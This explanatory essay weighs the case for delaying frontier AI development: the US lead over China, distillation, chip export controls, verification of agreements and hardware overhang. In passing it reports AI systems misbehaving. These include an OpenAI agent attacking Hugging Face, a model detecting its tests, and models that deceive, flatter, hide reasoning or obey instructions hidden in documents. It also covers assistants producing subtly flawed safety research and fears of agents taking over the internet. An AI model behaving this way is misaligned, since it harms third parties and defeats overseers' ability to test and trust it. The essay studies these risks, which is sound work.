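President Trump's case starts with the benefits of AI. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it had "some bad elements" and that people had to be careful with it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it. In September, he had answered Amodei's call for slower progress with "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry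 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

The administration also wants other countries to build on American technology, and promotes exporting chips, models and software as complete packages. A former congressman who supports this policy argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that customers who invest in a competing system are much harder to win back. On this view, a delay could do lasting damage even if American companies later regained their technical lead.

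The case for speed is strongest if AI will soon accelerate its own development, because a small lead could then grow into a large one. But that possibility is also one of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down. A lead of six to nine months also leaves room for some delay. A six-week delay would use up between 16% and 23% of it, even if having fewer American models to copy didn't slow Chinese developers at all.

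### How large the lead is

Estimates of the gap range from about three to nine months, partly because they compare different things. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Its separate estimate of about four months is for the gap between freely downloadable models and the best closed ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese downloadable models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reports. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

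These comparisons use release dates, so they miss models that companies are using only internally. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Tom's Hardware suggests the lead could grow to as much as nine months as Chinese companies lose access to chips and to American models' outputs.

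The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 also points out, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, that most estimates of the lead measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The lead that matters for a slowdown is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the follower is now where the leader was seven months ago, and the leader has gained eight points on some index since then. If the follower gains only six points every seven months, it will need more than nine months to catch up.

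Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that fear of losing to China will make any lead feel too small. If so, Amodei's argument could rule out ever slowing down, however large the measured lead is.

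### How much of the lead a delay uses up

If the whole American frontier stopped and China carried on unaffected, every month of delay would cost a month of the lead. But a follower that relies partly on copying will slow down too when there is less to copy. A simple formula allows for this:

remaining lead = L − d(1 − m)

If a developer with a lead of L months delays for d months, its remaining lead is L − d(1 − m), where m is the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying the leader. If the lead over China is six months, the delay is six weeks (1.4 months) and half of China's progress comes from copying, the remaining lead is 6 − 1.4 × 0.5, or 5.3 months. The lead runs out when the delay reaches L/(1 − m), which is 12 months in this example.

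| Delay, with a six-month lead | No copying (m = 0) | m = 0.25 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4.6 months left | 5.0 months left | 5.3 months left |
| Six months | Level | 1.5 months left | 3 months left |
| One year | China 6 months ahead | China 3 months ahead | Level |

The formula probably understates how much of its lead a developer loses in a short delay. A follower six months behind can keep copying models the leader has already released, so its progress may not slow until it has nearly caught up. In that case, m is close to zero at first, and a six-week delay leaves the leader 4.6 months ahead rather than 5.3.

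But few proposals would stop all progress. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers a cap on the computing power that companies use for research. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. If the same relationship holds for a cap, halving the computing power for research would slow it by only about 30%. Over a year, the American side would lose about 3.5 months of progress, rather than the six it would lose if research slowed in proportion to computing power.

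Delaying only the release of new models could widen the true gap between American and Chinese AI, because Chinese developers would wait longer for models to learn from while American research continued. According to ChinaTalk, such delays would probably preserve the American lead but reduce American companies' revenue.

### How much China copies

The best-known form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's own most powerful model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

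Those figures show that distillation is effective and common, but not how much of China's progress depends on it. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which should by itself put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

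IFP's one-half is a share of the lead, whereas m is a share of China's progress. If distillation closes half of whatever gap remains, then m is 0.5, and each month of an American halt would shrink the lead by half a month. If distillation instead gives China a fixed boost of 6.5 months, Chinese developers would draw level after 6.5 months of a halt. They would then have nothing better to copy and have to wait for their own research to catch up. Either way, they would overtake American ones only after about 13 months.

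Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese media account in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that copying Claude could keep closing the gap, but surpassing it this way would be difficult. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House.

Rivals can also learn from a leader without access to its models. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing from limited public information within seven months of its release. But Chinese developers have made much of their progress through their own work. More than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and Chinese developers have found important ways to use computing power more efficiently. China's government has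 rejected the distillation claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data taken by distillers by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. The company wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as serious. It also expects attackers to find ways around its defences. ChinaTalk notes that companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers using it for programming must still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, which are useful training data.

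Stopping the copying would enlarge the lead, but each month of delay would then reduce it by more, because the follower would depend on its own work. On IFP's numbers, the lead would be 13 months instead of 6.5, but m would be zero. A complete halt would still use up the lead in 13 months.

Parrack argues that the American lead can't be relied on if China can steal model weights overnight, and that time spent on security could protect it. Suppose a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, and a six-week delay to improve security would shorten that lead by 0.7 months because copying also slows down. The delay would save more of the lead than it loses, on average, if it cuts the chance of theft by at least 12 percentage points. If copying doesn't slow down, the cut must be at least 23 points.

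### Controls on chips

Export controls preserve a lead by slowing the follower. The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened them. In January 2026, it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. It capped these shipments at half of Nvidia's American sales (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). Since November 19, the government has also required licences for some chip shipments to overseas data centres that rent significant computing power to companies based in China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

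Congress is considering three stricter bills, all of which Amodei supports:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| Match Act | Press allies to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, then apply the limits to their companies; require American permission to service restricted machines already there |
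| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |

In early December, Senator Tim Scott became the last of the key lawmakers to approve adding bills that would tighten export controls on China to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the package. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had commented on the export-control bills in November without endorsing them.

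A Townhall contributor fears export controls will create stronger competitors. He voted in 1998 to restrict exports of American satellites, and says foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He sees the same pattern in Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

Huawei's growth is evidence that controls create demand for Chinese chips, but relaxing the controls might not reverse that growth. Esposito and Sergi report that Beijing planned to approve H200 purchases only in exceptional circumstances, even after Washington allowed the sales. Chip counts also don't measure computing power.

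Shortly before Scott's approval, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers to use software that can track where its chips are. This weakens a semiconductor industry group's objection that the proposed tracking is "potentially infeasible".

Export controls work slowly because Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already have. If the United States slows down, it may therefore lose ground to China immediately but have to wait years for the full benefit of the export-control bills.

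### Agreements between companies

If American companies slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others, but US antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Courts treat the most obvious cases as illegal per se, meaning a good purpose is no defence. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to postpone their next models could look like an illegal limit on output, whatever the motive. Companies could also use safety as an excuse to hold back products and keep prices high. A joint project to detect sabotage by AI models would be much easier to defend. Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, and that Congress create legal safe harbours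 for it. These steps would help companies share research but might not protect an agreement to slow down.

Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Fortune (2026) reports that he also signed the employees' July appeal for government help with pacing, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with one another.

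### Talks with China

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the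 incident channel was operating.

The channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese power grid the way OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, Washington would need to convince Beijing that it hadn't ordered the attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. The United States has no federal requirement for companies to report serious incidents.

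Nothing the US and Chinese governments have announced limits how fast either country develops AI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls, but the two aims may conflict. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described his September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto. However, China might be more willing to negotiate if it were falling further behind. There is little evidence either way.

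### How to check an agreement

Each country would need to check the other's compliance without trusting it. Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because large training runs need many chips. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a developer gets 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take 100,000 such chips about 29 days, or 10,000 chips more than nine months. The larger cluster would draw well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or anyone who monitors the power supply.

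Inspectors who found a large data centre would still need access to records of its work, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Both governments would fear spying, much as AI companies worry that embedded evaluators will leak their secrets. The Chip Security Act's tracking could help locate American chips, but it wouldn't cover Huawei's. More efficient training methods would also let a country make progress without breaking a limit on computing power, so the limit would have to tighten over time.

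The Toda Peace Institute proposes a United Nations process to design these checks, drawing on arms control between rivals. The institute wants an international body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. The proposal's weak point is that both countries would have to consent and admit inspectors, and Trump has rejected "globalist regulation."

### What Beijing wants

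China already regulates AI, but mainly products offered to the public. Rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to use lawfully obtained training data. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. The rules exempt models that companies research and develop but don't offer to the public, so the rules can delay a launch in China without limiting the training of a more powerful model.

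Some analysts doubt that Beijing is racing for superintelligence. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan said that national programmes such as "AI Plus" aim to put AI to use in manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services. A government with those priorities might have less reason to race ahead if the United States slowed down.

Chinese companies may have more ambitious goals than their government. According to AI Under Heaven, ChatGPT's success convinced DeepSeek's chief executive that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) was a good bet. Chan also notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence.

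Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei says. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and engineering talent also matter. Parrack's estimates support his doubt about a brief Chinese lead. They put US computing power at about nine times China's, so the United States could run about nine times as much AI even if the two countries' models were equally capable.

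## Whether delay makes AI safer or more dangerous

Delaying AI development has drawbacks, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a disaster. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so people argue about what researchers would do with the extra time and what other developers would do in the meantime.

### What the time is for

When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the time. Models then could not act as coherent agents or carry out serious deception. He writes that studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

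He would use the time for four kinds of work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*:

- **Operational excellence:** running training and security without avoidable mistakes, such as the false assumption about internet access behind OpenAI's September pause.
- **Alignment:** improving the training methods that shape a model's behaviour.
- **Interpretability:** studying what happens inside a model, which might reveal a goal that its answers conceal.
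- **Testing:** finding better ways to evaluate models. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says Astra could tell it was in a test about half the time.

Amodei also wants more time for public debate. Better AI does little to speed up a legislature. The audits required by Illinois's law will begin about 18 months after the governor signed it.

The best evidence that a short pause can help is that OpenAI fixed flaws in its sandbox during its September pause. The company could have looked for them while training continued, but its most capable models would have been running in the flawed sandbox. None of the 2026 pauses is known to have produced a comparable advance in alignment.

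Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. Lifland, who works at Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely. If Lifland is right, a one-year delay could still be worthwhile, but it would leave most of the problem unsolved.

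### Grace's earlier case for slowing down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published three months before the 2023 letter, Katja Grace argued that people who feared extinction had dismissed delay too quickly. They had spent years on the extraordinarily ambitious project of trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet they considered it unrealistic to persuade people to slow down. Grace used "slowing down" to cover reducing the general pace of AI, moving people and money from riskier to safer research, and halting some kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety.

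She pointed out that people already hold back many valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. For example, countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, even though no explicit agreement stops them and doing so might give them an advantage. This is good evidence against the claim that competition makes every useful technology inevitable. But AI makes money much sooner than human genetic modification would, so the temptation to continue is stronger.

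Another of her examples shows that society can hold back a technology for decades, even when doing so may lead to many deaths. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Grace also argued that people often coordinate without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost nobody wants to. If developers agreed that a certain kind of AI would probably kill them too, they would have little reason to build it. Coordination is harder in the race model, where each developer sees some danger but still prefers to win.

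### Whether safety research needs the newest models

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the opposing view. Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that alignment depends on a feedback loop in which researchers watch a model misbehave, correct it and see whether the correction works. A pause would restrict them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a warning. Researchers then had no general-purpose model to study and relied heavily on theory, much of which she considers useless or misleading.

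Belrose's argument is somewhat weaker now. If development stopped at today's models, researchers could study agents that attack other companies and hide their reasoning, which would give them much more to study than GPT-4 did. They could also keep using today's models as research assistants.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) suggests how useful such assistants could be. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic, which makes the model.

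For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small AI model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents learned from one another's scores before trying again. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The program rejected methods that significantly damaged the small model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

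Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

They combined several tests with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closed 50% of the gap on each of two tests scored 50%, while one that closed 90% on the first and 10% on the second scored 30%.

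For all ten problems, the top-ranked method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for the same problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it may be luck.

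Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Safety researchers may therefore be able to make progress during a pause with models they already have. But if a problem can be fixed this quickly, it is a poor reason to delay development for months.

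The study covers only problems that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. They expect some harder problems to appear only when agents work for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability. This possibility is a better argument for delay, because researchers would need time as well as better tools.

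AI assistants could also make a delay less useful than it appears. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that even assistants that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A developer could then end its pause wrongly believing it had solved the alignment problem. The risk is greatest on questions whose answers can't be reliably scored, and Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided such questions.

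Belrose's objection is therefore strongest against a halt of many years. Researchers might eventually learn all they can from existing models, or spend years fixing faults that the next generation would not have.

### The hardware overhang

Belrose also fears a sudden jump in capability when a pause ends. If chips continue to improve while training stops, developers can then train a much more powerful model than the last one. Scott Alexander sets out the same objection in *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten. Gradual progress lets people find faults in relatively simple systems first, while after a sudden jump they could face a model unlike any they have tested.

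The size of the jump depends on how much "effective compute" accumulates. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If available computing power grows by a factor h each year and algorithms improve by a factor a, a halt of t years allows a jump of

(h × a)^t

Suppose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. If training stops for a year while both keep growing, effective computing power could jump 7.5-fold when training resumes. The jump shrinks quickly if companies buy fewer chips or do less research on algorithms during the halt.

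| During the halt | Yearly growth (h × a) | Jump after six weeks | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms continue as before | 2.5 × 3 | 1.26 times | 7.5 times | 56 times |
| Chip purchases slow | 1.5 × 3 | 1.19 times | 4.5 times | 20 times |
| Algorithm research slows | 2.5 × 1.5 | 1.16 times | 3.75 times | 14 times |
| Both slow | 1.5 × 1.5 | 1.10 times | 2.25 times | 5 times |
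| Chip purchases stop, algorithms continue | 1 × 3 | 1.14 times | 3 times | 9 times |

These growth rates are illustrative. The table suggests that overhang is a minor problem for a delay of a few weeks and could be a serious one for a halt of a year or more.

Without the halt, developers would have gained the same 7.5-fold increase over the year, probably through several models. If they use the whole increase as soon as the halt ends, they return to roughly their original schedule without having tested the models in between. The halt would still give safety researchers a year before the next model, but later models would arrive only slightly later than without the halt.

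A 7.5-fold jump in effective compute doesn't make a model 7.5 times as capable, since returns on computing power diminish, as Belrose herself notes. If a model's error rate fell with the 0.1 power of effective compute, the jump would reduce errors by about 18%. That could still be dangerous if the eliminated errors were all that had stopped the model from completing a cyberattack.

Companies would probably buy chips more slowly during a long halt. Developers buy many of them because they expect a better model to bring in more revenue. If they couldn't train one for years, investors would have less reason to pay for new data centres, and chipmakers less reason to expand their factories.

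But companies also need chips to run existing models for customers. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that today's AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, given enough data centres. Those data centres would add to the overhang, because developers could later use many of the same chips for training. A halt that does little economic harm may therefore leave a larger overhang.

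Companies would also behave differently depending on when they expected the halt to end. If they knew it would end in a year, they would have good reason to stockpile chips. Stockpiling would be a much worse investment if the end depended on a safety result that might take five years.

A regulator could reduce the jump by letting training resume in stages, but this would be slow. Suppose effective compute continues to grow 7.5 times a year after a one-year halt, and the regulator lets developers double the effective compute of their largest training run every three months. Developers would need about two years and eight months to catch up with the available compute, because it would keep growing too. During that period, their largest training runs would also grow faster than if there had been no halt. Belrose doubts that politicians would stick to such a schedule, especially with other countries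 catching up.

### Who carries on during a halt

According to Alexander's article, a weakly enforced pause could also hurt the companies that care most about safety, because they are the most likely to obey it, and leave AI development to less careful rivals. Belrose expects the least cautious researchers to move to companies in countries that have not paused. She also expects illegal projects to train models remotely on foreign chips, and presumes these projects would be less careful than legal ones.

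Secret projects will become harder to detect as training gets cheaper and requires fewer chips. Belrose cites a doubling of chips' price-performance every 2.5 years, which is an increase of about 32% a year. If algorithms also became 3 times as efficient each year, the cost of training a model of fixed ability would fall by about three-quarters annually. A run that cost $1 billion at the start of a pause would cost about $64 million after two years and $4 million after four.

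If algorithmic progress slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same training run would still cost about $65 million after four years. Limiting research as well as training could therefore keep a pause enforceable for longer. It would also be more intrusive, and Belrose worries that safety researchers would need government approval for ordinary experiments.

She assumed that a realistic pause would not be international, but she also opposed a global one because she feared that a world authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. This is a serious objection to giving one body unlimited power over computing, but it applies much less to two governments inspecting each other's largest data centres.

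Governments can limit only what they can check. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, compares limits on AI with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty allowed underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. A limit on how fast AI improves itself would be similarly hard to check, because outsiders can't see what a data centre's chips are doing.

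The article also describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a follower. In one case, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it. According to the article, the follower changes course when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not when its supply of chips falls. If that is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China could do more to secure a joint slowdown than export controls, which mainly gain time.

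### When to delay, and what

A later delay gives researchers more informative models to study and better AI assistants, while an earlier one gives more time for work that can't be rushed, such as writing laws, training evaluators and developing ways to verify an agreement. Delaying earlier also leaves more room for error, because developers with unreliable tests may not know when a model has become dangerous.

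In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefer to prepare now and slow down later if necessary. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues propose setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want to avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious companies.

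Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible. He hopes this would convince China that the United States was serious, and would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. His plan loses less time than Fist and Khan's if the threat is close, but sacrifices more if it is distant. Their plan, however, fails if officials recognise the threshold only after a company has crossed it.

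Amodei would begin with narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and seek a limit on AI self-improvement later. The Indian Express reports that he thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years could make broader limits easier to negotiate. But he fears that agents could take over the internet much sooner, within 6 to 12 months. Until broader limits are agreed, his plan relies mainly on restraint within democratic countries.

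He also hasn't separated two reasons for opposing a pause. Mowshowitz asks him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If he says yes, his main disagreement with Lifland is about whether China would join. If he says no, he must be relying on AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

The step a company delays can matter more than the length of the delay. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that delaying a pre-training run by six weeks, as Anthropic did, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly low. If a company instead always waited 14 days before using its new models for capability research, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for a law,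 would postpone it by about two months.

These are median results from one group's model, with wide uncertainty. The figure for the longer wait also depends on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the results show why delaying training by six weeks shouldn't count as delaying danger by six weeks. Anthropic's delay may still have been worthwhile if it made the model's weights harder to steal.

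A fixed delay is easy to understand and check, but it can end before the safety work is finished. Companies also know when it will end and can have their chips ready by then. A conditional delay lasts until developers meet a safety standard, so it fits the purpose better, but it is hard to decide who should judge whether they have met it. Developers would press for a weak standard, while opponents of AI could demand proof that nobody can provide and turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban.

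Biologists faced a similar choice in 1974, when they voluntarily halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the risk, although they had not proved it harmless. AI developers would find this harder, since they have much more money at stake and can't contain a widely released model in a laboratory. A workable compromise might combine a minimum waiting period, published conditions for extending it, and regular review by people outside the industry.

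### When a delay reduces risk

A simple formula shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose a careful developer is about to build a dangerous model. If it delays, safety work lowers the chance of a disaster by b, but a larger jump in capability raises it by j. There is also a chance, q, that the delay lets a less careful rival get there first. The rival's model is riskier by x than the careful developer's would have been without the delay. The delay reduces risk if

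(1 − q)(b − j) > qx

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety work lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, the jump adds 1 point and the rival's model is 10 points riskier. The delay then helps if the rival's chance of getting there first is below about 17%. If the rival's model is only 2 points riskier, the delay helps if that chance is below 50%. Who is behind the leader can therefore matter as much as how far behind they are.

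A delay makes things worse, even when no rival takes advantage of it, if the jump in capability after development resumes adds more risk than the delay removes. For a delay to remove much risk, it has to hold back the capability that creates the danger, and developers have to use the time for safety work they would not otherwise finish. Keeping the jump small requires a short delay, slower growth in chips and algorithms, or a gradual restart. To limit the risk that rivals take advantage of the delay, a developer needs a sufficient lead or an agreement that its rivals actually follow.

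A delay of a few weeks by a leading company can meet these conditions fairly easily because j and q are both small, though b may be small too. A one-year halt by the United States alone is much riskier, since it could use up the US lead over China and leave a large overhang. If both countries halted for several years, researchers would have more time to make b large, but the governments would have to detect cheating and agree on how to restart.
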